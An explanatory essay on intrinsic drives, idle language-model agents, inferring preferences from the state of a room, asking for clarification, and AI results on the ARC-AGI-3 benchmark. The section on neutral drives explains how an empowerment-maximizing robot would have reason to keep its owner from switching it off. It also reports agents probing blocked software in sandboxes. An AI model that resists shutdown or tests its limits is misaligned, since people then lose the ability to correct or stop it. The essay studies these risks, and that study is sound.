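In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved the drives of a population of simulated creatures. Each creature inherited two neural networks, one that controlled its actions and changed with learning, and another that stayed fixed for life and rated how good the creature's situation was. Whenever the rating rose, the creature became more likely to repeat what it had just done. Survival itself was never rewarded, but creatures whose inherited ratings led them to behave sensibly lived longer and left more offspring, much as rats with an appetite for salt presumably did.

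In both cases, something outside the agent selects the drive. A designer who solves the optimal reward problem has to know F, so the objective is unstated only to the agent. In Ackley and Littman's world, survival selected the drive. The drive also suits the conditions in which it was selected, and the agent keeps it if they change. The agent in the example would still make its trips to the water even if it became able to eat while thirsty.

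### Agents that set their own goals

Some agents choose particular goals to practise. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) uses the word "autotelic" for agents that represent their own goals, choose between them and reward themselves for reaching them. The reward can be as simple as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Choosing the goal takes most of the skill. An agent that always reaches a junction, never opens a locked door and climbs a step in four out of ten attempts will usually learn most by practising the step.

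An agent with no assigned task can usually choose only from a range of goals that its designer has defined, such as positions or images. Colas and Teodorescu (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, used a language model to widen that range. The model described what the agent had just achieved, suggested harder goals made up of steps the agent had mastered, and supplied a reward function for each goal. In a text-based world, the agent learned a wide variety of skills without any hand-coded goals. The suggested goals resemble things a person might want to do, probably because the model was trained on human writing.

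In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) made the language model itself the agent. It can take in prompts and feedback from a user, but it sets its own tasks and makes lasting changes to its environment. Its instructions still include a step for inventing a task. Other researchers have left that step out to see whether a model will invent one anyway.

### Language models with nothing to do

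In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models that were leading at the time, three times each. In each run, a harness called the model ten times in a row. Each call included the model's previous notes and a statement that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could do little besides store memories and send messages to a human operator. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

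| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophized about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent designed an algorithm inspired by ants that mark bad routes and wrote code for it. It couldn't run the code, so it looked for bugs by reasoning through it. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and called the failed prediction an exciting discovery.

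The prompt wasn't entirely neutral. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and explained its memory and cycles, which made the agent itself an obvious subject when it had almost nothing else to explore. But GPT-5 and o3 received the same prompt and started projects every time, so the differences between models can't be due to the prompt. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation of the behaviour.

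Many models do much less. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models prompts like "Do what you want" in folders of records from invented public services, such as a city's budget round. The records included unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision. Agents read the records in 96.9% of 1,800 open-ended runs, but only 18.7% of runs were productive, meaning the agent wrote something or set itself a task. In 80.3%, agents wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. The productive share ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, though most of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. In a nearly empty folder, the same models had a similar overall share, 16.0%, and a similar ranking.

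In some of the idle runs, the agent may have been waiting for instructions. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, it said it needed an instruction, but the harness gave it no way to ask for one. When the researchers set an explicit task, the agent produced something in 86.0% of runs.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave each of 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 a simulated body on an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left it alone for 30 hours. Every hour the harness put the objects back and cleared the model's context, but the agent kept its notes. The agents built towers, bowled the rock at cubes arranged as pins and tested how far they could throw. One drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes to avoid repeats. Another cancelled its own juggling record after realizing that the cubes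 had never left its hands, then tried again under stricter rules.

Some of what the agents learned was useful later, as with rats in an empty maze. When agents had an hour to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, those with 30 hours' experience averaged 10.3 objects and new agents averaged 3.5. Cloos and colleagues then deleted individual techniques from the agents' notes. One agent's average fell from six five-block towers to two when it lost its entries on making extra cubes by throwing the rock. But another agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased that entry.

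These agents had a file describing them as curious and easily bored. Five more Claude agents without the file, and with a much shorter prompt, took up a similar range of activities, so the file does not fully explain what the agents did. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the file but did far less. They also ran in different coding software, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

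### Goals or habits?

Language models have strong habits even when they are not acting as agents. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models fragments such as "Actually," to continue. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. Llama models most often wrote literary text, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had seen many in training. When the researchers put a fragment in the usual chat format, models often asked what the user wanted, as many of Kozachek and Srivastava's idle agents did. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 27,803 records from 80 models and reports that, after controlling for the task and the harness, agents' behaviour has a stable structure that depends on the underlying model.

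Habit therefore explains which activity a model takes up better than it explains what the model does next. One island agent tried to reach the highest point and fell short. It then discovered that it could place the rock, carried it up a hill, stacked cubes on it and jumped from the top. The agent changed its method when the first one failed but kept pursuing the same outcome, which counts as evidence of a goal in the behavioural tests. But most of these goals lasted an hour or two, and none of the studies shows an agent pursuing one outcome across different worlds. Most likely, training and the prompt supply a range of activities, and a capable model then pursues the one it chooses as a real but short-lived goal. A better test would be to make an agent's favourite activity impossible or pointless and observe what it does instead.

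### Is a neutral drive safe?

Drives such as curiosity and empowerment favour some states or events over others, even though they are defined without reference to a task. Any drive that guides behaviour has to do this, because if an agent valued everything equally, all policies would tie, as they do in the empty maze. People may not like the states or events a drive favours, so an agent that has one is not necessarily harmless.

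If the robot in Alice's room is curious and has never seen a vase break, it can't predict where the pieces will land, so it gets a large reward the first time it knocks the vase over. If it is learning distinguishable skills, it can earn a full bit of reward from two skills that differ only in whether the vase ends up whole. If it is maximizing empowerment, it may protect the vase, because it can still move or break an intact vase but can't restore a broken one.

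If Alice switches the robot off, all its action sequences lead to the same result and its empowerment is 0 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment and understands this has a reason to keep her away from the switch, although nobody told it to value staying on. Burda and colleagues' agents showed a mild version of this effect when they avoided death to keep seeing new things. The empowerment formula includes only the robot's own actions and sensors, so Alice's options matter only where they affect the robot's.

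Language models left without a task have behaved mildly so far. None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running past the end of its session. Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents tested their limits in an average of 0.34 turns per open-ended run, mostly by reasoning about blocked software, compared with 0.87 in the nearly empty folder. But Szeider's agents could only take notes and send messages, and Kozachek and Srivastava's could only change files in a sandbox, so neither study shows what such agents would do with more power. Cloos and colleagues recommend letting agents play only in contained environments with extra monitoring, and warn that more self-direction could make agents less willing to follow instructions.

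## Can an agent work out what people want from the state of the world?

The robot that Shah and colleagues proposed infers what Alice wants from the state of her room. A curious robot may break her vase and a robot that maximizes empowerment may protect it, but neither takes her wishes into account. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates this inference with a house of cards. Someone must have built it, and people rarely put that much effort into something they don't care about, so a visitor knows not to knock it over even if nobody says so.

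### How much does an intact vase reveal?

Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice cares about the vase and that she is indifferent to it. She has crossed the room five times. If she cares, she never breaks the vase. If she is indifferent, she has a one in two chance of breaking it on each trip, so it survives all five with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. Bayes' rule then gives

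P(cares | intact) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/32) = 32/33

or about 97%. After a single trip the answer would be only 2/3. If the vase stood in a corner that Alice never passes, it would survive whether or not she cared, and the probability would stay at one half. An intact vase is therefore evidence only to the extent that an indifferent person would probably have broken it.

### Simulating the past

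Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this calculation for many possible wants at once. It describes Alice's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases and the number of apples in baskets, and estimates the weights, θ (theta). It assumes that Alice chooses well but not perfectly. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the reward she can expect afterwards. If walking round the vase is worth one unit more to her than walking through it, she is about 2.7 times as likely to walk round it, and if it is worth five units more, about 150 times as likely.

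The probability of finding the room in its observed state, s₀, is then

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

where the sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that could have ended in s₀. The algorithm searches for the weights that best explain s₀, taking into account a prior over the weights. It then adds the inferred reward to whatever reward Alice specified, and the robot plans for the total.

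The researchers compared this robot with three others in small grid worlds. The first followed only the specified reward. The second was also penalized for any change in the room's features, and the third for making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
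| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect, no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instruction mentions it | Succeeds | Partly succeeds | Partly succeeds | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instruction omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

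In the train test, the robot that was penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the penalized robots had no reason to pick anything. The robot that used the state of the world saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, worked out that Alice must have put them there, and picked more.

The far-away vase test uses the vase in the corner again. The robot knew where Alice had started and that her route didn't pass near the vase, so it inferred almost nothing about the vase and walked through it. When Shah and colleagues instead had the robot treat every starting state as equally likely, it avoided the vase, because Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have broken the vase. Uncertainty about the starting state weakened the robot's inferences in some of the other tests,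 but the robot still passed them.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it becomes more confident that she wants the vase intact, because the vase has apparently survived more trips. But it also becomes less inclined to pick apples, because it infers that someone who collected only two in 100 steps didn't want them much.

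### From grid worlds to moving bodies

Adding up every possible past is feasible in a small grid but not for a body with continuously moving joints. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples plausible pasts instead. It trains one network to predict which action came just before a given state, and another to predict the state before that action. Running the two repeatedly from the observed state produces a history. The algorithm then simulates forward from the start of that history what someone with the currently estimated reward would have done.

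Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. The histories simulated backwards from the room's current state contain an intact vase, but the forward simulations break it. The algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases until the histories and forward simulations agree. It also learns its own features, whereas people wrote them by hand for the grid worlds.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies. They trained an expert on the true reward and gave the algorithm between one and 50 snapshots of the expert in motion, including the speed of each joint. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah running, the algorithm learned to run forwards and scored about 35% as much as the expert. From one snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, the algorithm learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. Jumping was harder to learn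 from one snapshot, probably because a body in mid-air could be partway through many different jumps. With 50 snapshots, the algorithm matched the original jump fairly closely.

A much simpler method, which rewards the agent for resembling the snapshot, did better at running. With one snapshot, it reached 49% of the expert's score running forwards and 93% running backwards, compared with 43% backwards for the full method. But the simpler method scored 6 out of 1,000 at keeping a pole upright, and its attempts at balancing and jumping looked nothing like the originals. The full method averaged 303 with the pole, though its three runs varied so much that one must have nearly succeeded and the other two almost completely failed. Simulating the past seems worthwhile mainly when resembling the snapshot isn't enough to reproduce the skill.

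### When the room is misleading

The robot needs a world model to tell what Alice did from what happened by itself. If it doesn't know that the roof leaks, it may conclude that she deliberately put a puddle on the floor. It also needs at least a rough idea of how the room started out, and suitable features to describe the room. If the reward is unrestricted, the robot may infer a reward of 1 for the exact state observed and 0 for every other state, in which case it would leave everything as it is.

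The state also has to result from somebody's choices. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean a messy room, so its state is a poor guide to how clean he wants it. Shah and colleagues point out that their method would not detect that people want oxygen in the air, because people did not put it there. Most rooms have more than one occupant, but the algorithm attributes a room's whole state to a single person. A locked cupboard in a shared kitchen, for example, may reflect one person's wishes and another's habits.

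Even if the robot correctly infers what Alice wanted in the past, that may not be what she wants it to do now. She may have picked apples yesterday and want the robot to do something else today. Her inferred reward will usually favour keeping the room as it is, while most instructions ask for a change. Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward to the reward for following the instruction, using a weight that they tuned, but suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

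### Why watching someone is not enough

A complete film of Alice's behaviour would avoid the need to reconstruct the past, but it would not be enough to determine what she wants, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified this problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. If someone in the T-maze always turns left, a reward of 1 at the left end explains this, and so does 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. A reward of 0 everywhere also fits, since every policy is then optimal.

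Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it could make a mild preference for turning left look like a strong one. Shah and colleagues' assumption that people choose noisily also rules out the zero reward, because someone who wanted nothing would turn left only half the time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the problem inherently ill-posed, since infinitely many rewards could explain the same behaviour.

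All these methods assume that people are at least roughly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the observer has to learn this too. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy

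π = p(R)

and has to split it into its two parts. Alice may want the vase intact and plan sensibly. She may want nothing and act from fixed habits. She may want, at each moment, only to do exactly what she is doing. Or she may hate everything she does and always pick the worst action available. All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation can separate them.

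Preferring the simplest explanation would probably favour the three absurd explanations over a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the simplest explanation as the one that the shortest computer program can produce. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate Alice's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than that behaviour. The absurd explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation probably has to add a great deal, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what Alice would pay for chocolate, and how much it affects what she would pay for wine.

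Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim that sensible explanations are more complex a conjecture. But another of their results doesn't depend on it. Given any explanation of someone's behaviour, reversing both the reward and the planner gives another that fits equally well and is about as simple. If we add to the vase calculation an Alice who wants the vase broken but always does the opposite of what she wants, and treat the three possibilities as equally likely at first, the answer changes:

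| Alice | Chance that the vase survives | Probability after seeing it intact |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the vase | 1 | 32/65, about 49% |
| Wants it broken but always acts against her wishes | 1 | 32/65, about 49% |
| Is indifferent | 1/32 | 1/65, about 2% |

The answer of 32/33 therefore depended on leaving the perverse Alice out. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption about people that the robot could not learn by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

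The result is less damaging than it appears, because an engineer can tell the robot that people usually act in their own interests. Less extreme cases are harder. If Alice says she is giving up cake and then eats a slice, she may have wanted the cake more than she admitted, or she may have given in to a temptation she would rather resist. Both explanations treat her as fairly sensible, so assuming that she is doesn't help the robot choose between them.

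### When does the remaining doubt matter?

Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes none of Alice's choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between rewards cannot be detected even with unlimited data. They consider ambiguity a problem only if the rewards that fit the data would lead to different results in the intended use.

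One hidden difference is potential shaping, which gives each place s a number Φ(s) (phi) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the kitchen has a potential of 1,000, everywhere else has 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Entering the kitchen now brings an extra reward of 900. Leaving on the next move brings a penalty of 1,000, which is discounted to 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. The visit therefore gains nothing, and we cannot tell from Alice's behaviour whether her reward includes the extra terms. But a robot that adopts this reward with a discount factor of 0.89 gains 900 − 890 = 10 from each visit, so it may spend its time walking in and out of the kitchen.

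The agent also can't learn how Alice feels about moves that she is unable to make. If a gate to the stairs is always locked, nothing she does shows how she would feel about the robot going through it, so the inferred reward for that move could be anything. An error in that reward does no harm while the gate stays locked, but it could once someone unlocks it.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that these problems arise more generally. If people choose noisily, as Shah and colleagues assume, little ambiguity about their reward remains in the environment where the robot watched them. But the inferred reward may still lead to bad behaviour where the transitions or discount factor are different. A tiny error in the assumed transitions or discount factor can also make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the real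 one.

These theorems concern the worst case among all possible rewards, and few people have a reward with a hidden potential of 1,000. A robot with sensible expectations about what people want might do much better. But the battery test shows a mild form of the problem. The robot saw that a battery was missing and the train was running, and concluded both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The mistake did no harm in that room, but in a house with a drawer full of batteries, the same robot might throw them away.

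### Staying uncertain and asking

If the evidence fits several rewards, the robot can keep all of them in mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea in 2017 to rewards that designers write by hand, and called it inverse reward design. They treat the written reward as evidence, on the assumption that the designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the settings they had in mind:

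P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

A designer who has only wooden and carpeted floors in mind may write a reward for a robot that doesn't mention glass. The robot would behave the same way on those floors whatever value the reward gave to stepping on glass, so the omission is no evidence that glass is safe to walk on. A robot that plans for the worse possibilities will go round the first sheet of glass it meets. It will also go round a harmless new kind of tile, so asking the designer might be less trouble than avoiding everything unfamiliar.

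In Alice's room, suppose the penalty is 4 for taking a detour, 20 for breaking a vase she cares about, and 1 for interrupting her with a question. Let P be the probability that she cares. The expected penalty is then 20P for walking straight on, 4 for the detour, and 1 + 4P for asking, since after asking the robot takes the detour only if she says yes. For the vase in the corner, P is 1/2 and these penalties are 10, 4 and 3, so the robot should ask. For the vase that survived five trips, P is 32/33 and the expected penalty for asking is about 4.9, compared with 4 for the detour, so the robot should take the detour without asking. With these penalties, asking is worthwhile only if P is between 1/16 and 3/4.

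Researchers study this kind of decision as an assistance game. A person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to infer it from what the person does, and can ask questions if the game allows them. Laidlaw and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. Earlier work mostly used tiny grids with about ten possible reward settings, while *AssistanceZero* used building tasks in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its assistant predicts what the person will do next and what they are trying to build, then plans ahead while accounting for its uncertainty about both. People took fewer actions themselves when they built houses with its help.

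An assistant in such a game also has a reason to let the person switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan is bad. That reason weakens as the assistant becomes more certain of the person's reward, even if the assistant is wrong. Asking the person what they want doesn't remove the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, because an answer is also behaviour, and the assistant has to assume that people mostly say what they want. That assumption is usually safer than a detailed model of how Alice walks across a room, though she may have no ready answer about things she has never considered.

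### Do language models ask or guess?

A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases and their owners, so it may not need evidence from five trips to leave a vase alone. But it can still fail to notice that an instruction leaves out something only the user knows. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and give a confident wrong answer. Prompting alone did not solve this, because the models either asked for clarification every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

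An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that do research for users, counts this separately from asking and from failing to notice that the request left something out. Stating an assumption makes sense when mistakes are easy to correct, since a user can send back a report that rests on the wrong one. But an agent that assumes Alice doesn't care about the vase may find out too late that she does.

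*LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with some details removed and a simulated user who could supply them. Of the runs in which the agent asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38%, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of these runs, and in 48% of those that failed. Poor questioning may have caused some of these failures, but a hard task could also make an agent both ask too little and fail. Even with a user ready to answer, the agents performed worse than they did with full instructions.

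Training can improve an agent's questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) treats each exchange as a Bayesian update and values a question by how much the answer increases the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. A question about the vase in the corner would score well, while one about the vase that survived five trips would add little. Li and colleagues similarly reward a question for making the correct answer more likely, and add a separate reward for asking only when the query is ambiguous. Both methods require the right answer during training, which is easy to provide in a benchmark but much harder to provide for everything Alice might want.

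An agent that always asked for clarification would never miss a vague instruction, but it would also ask when the instruction was clear. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore also measures how often an agent is right about whether to ask. Its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right decision in 83.95% of all cases, including those with clear instructions. Other methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in how often they were right. For programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to prefer questions that the user can answer and that affect the result. The model matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

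The user in that experiment was simulated as well, and a real one might lose patience or not know the answer. The harness also matters, since *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with ambiguous or missing information, found that the same change of harness can make one model more successful and another less so. A model that handles vague instructions well in one product may do worse in another.

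## How well do current AI systems discover the aim of an unfamiliar game?

The player of an unfamiliar game may have to find out its aim by playing. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 such games. The best AI models scored below 1% that month, but by November one had scored 100%.

### A game without instructions

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, this can be pressing one of up to five keys, pressing an undo key or clicking on a cell. Nothing moves while the player thinks. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. In the game cd82, which appears in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to work out, without any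 text, that the aim is to reproduce a picture in the top left corner by turning a bucket of paint and dipping it.

The official prompt in the technical report opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Its other three sentences cover only how to submit a move and what carries over to the next turn, so the prompt doesn't define winning. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model receives the new grid and the current level number after each action. It never sees its score.

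The aim is unstated, but the level number goes up when the model reaches it. This signals that the model's recent moves achieved something, like the food in the maze that appears on the left only after a visit to the right. The designers made the first level easy enough for a player to stumble on this signal. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts, but on later levels the designers wanted it to succeed no more than once in 10,000. A player who learns nothing from winning the first level is therefore unlikely to win another.

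ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* defines goal-setting, one part of the test, as choosing a target from the agent's "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, describes it as identifying target states when rewards are sparse. The later description is more accurate, because each game has a win condition that its designer chose and the player has to find.

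### What a score means

If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. A model that takes fewer actions than the person earns a small, capped bonus. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. Only actions count, so thinking time doesn't affect the score.

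The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level the model finishes earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. A model with an overall score of 0.5% must therefore have finished levels worth at most an eighth of the total, so its low score can't come from finishing every level slowly.

An agent can also finish levels without identifying any aim. StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in 2025, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those, somewhat like a curious agent. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. In March 2026, frontier language models, which could state theories about the aim, scored less than a tenth of that percentage, though on a different set of games.

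### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. From September, the scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the model its observations and carries out its moves. The foundation's Standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the later models' scores under both harnesses, from results the foundation released on 4 December.

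| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness or its predecessors | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't include the harness used. The list's figures for the other three recent models match their adapter scores, so the 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

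The same list shows that many models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on the foundation's previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The older benchmark gives examples of a pattern for the model to apply, so the kind of answer required is clear. Having to find the aim may account for part of the drop, but the new games also require long sequences of moves, and the scores do not show how much each factor contributes.

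### How much does memory matter?

In July, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts because a model that had proved an open conjecture seemed unlikely to struggle so much with two-dimensional puzzles. The official harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after every move.

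The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so about 42 grids alone would fill that space. People need around 50 actions to finish the sixth level of the public game vc33. A model that took as many would lose the beginning of the level from its history before reaching the end.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarizing older material instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair to use, though he saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different ones.

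ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which gives a better idea of how much retained reasoning matters. Raising the effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 98.4% to 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning before each move apparently made up for some of the earlier reasoning the model had lost, and made little difference when the adapter retained it. At medium effort, the test also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 compared with $48,000 without it.

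The Standard harness gives the model a memory, but the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter. A player of cd82 might note that one key turns the bucket but leave out the picture in the corner, because nothing has yet connected the two. Lampinen and colleagues' models had a similar difficulty with objects they had passed but never had to find. The model may also fail to record theories it has already rejected, and then waste moves testing them again.

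Competition entries have handled this with methods more open than hidden reasoning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas about a game with short runs of actions, then saves confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and useful scripts in files that outlast its context window. Using an open model on a single graphics processor with no internet access, it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the files alone can't explain the score. The winners of the competition's paper prize, Alexis Fox and co-authors, keep a complete record of what the model saw and did, and let the model search it with code.

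Memory is not sufficient for every game. An earlier harness that Fox and colleagues built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The gap between harnesses shows that the leading models can usually work out an unfamiliar game if they keep track of their own attempts. But none of these comparisons measures separately whether a model has forgotten the aim, the rules or its plan, so they don't show that the models had been failing because they forgot the aim.

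### Wrong aims in the spring

Earlier, the foundation had studied 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. The official runs did not show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the foundation ran it again in a mode meant to elicit explanations. The models made these errors while the harness was discarding their reasoning, which may partly explain some of the errors.

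Both models often mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to clear bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's suggestion that the object in the middle might be the ball. The model took its aim as well as its rules from Breakout, so it spent its actions on a task that was not part of the game.

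In another game, cn04, which shows no score, Opus 4.7 worked out at step 23 that it should rotate a shape and then place it. But it wrongly took complete overlap between the shapes as its target, and by step 60 it was also trying to advance a nonexistent progress bar along the top row. Its actions made sense for the aim it had inferred, but pursuing that aim, however skilfully, would not have finished the level.

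The most instructive failure was Opus 4.7's attempt at the game ka59. It finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The game actually involved matching shapes and pushing things, but the first level could be completed with the wrong theory. When that theory failed on the second level, the model became fixed on the idea that it should "click each target to fill it". It never recovered, and scored 2% on the game.

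Finishing a level shows the player that something in the preceding moves was right, but not which part. In ka59, the false theory and the true one both fitted the first success, like the lamp and the food in the robot's maze. Opus 4.7 could have tried a click that would have had different results under the two theories. The error ended with the game because nobody was updating the model's weights, whereas training can make a wrong goal permanent.

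ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 generated more hypotheses and was more likely to mention the right one, but didn't act on it. In the game ar25, it identified the mirrored movements, then raised Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as possibilities. To find an unstated aim, a player has to commit to a guess long enough to test it and drop it if the test fails.

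The Decoder expected the analysis to strengthen the case of critics who see language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. That was a reasonable reading of the two models' replays, but it held for language models in general only until September.

### Theories precise enough to fail

The foundation highlighted how GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic world model. The model wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Claude Opus 5 doing something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

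A rule in this form is easier to refute than a resemblance to Breakout. Suppose a model thinks that a piece has a mirror image on the other side of a grid whose columns run from 0 to 63. It can write

mirror column = 63 − column

and predict that when the piece moves from column 10 to column 11, the image will move from 53 to 52. If the image goes to 54, the rule is wrong, and the model knows this after one move. "This looks a bit like Pong" would have survived either result.

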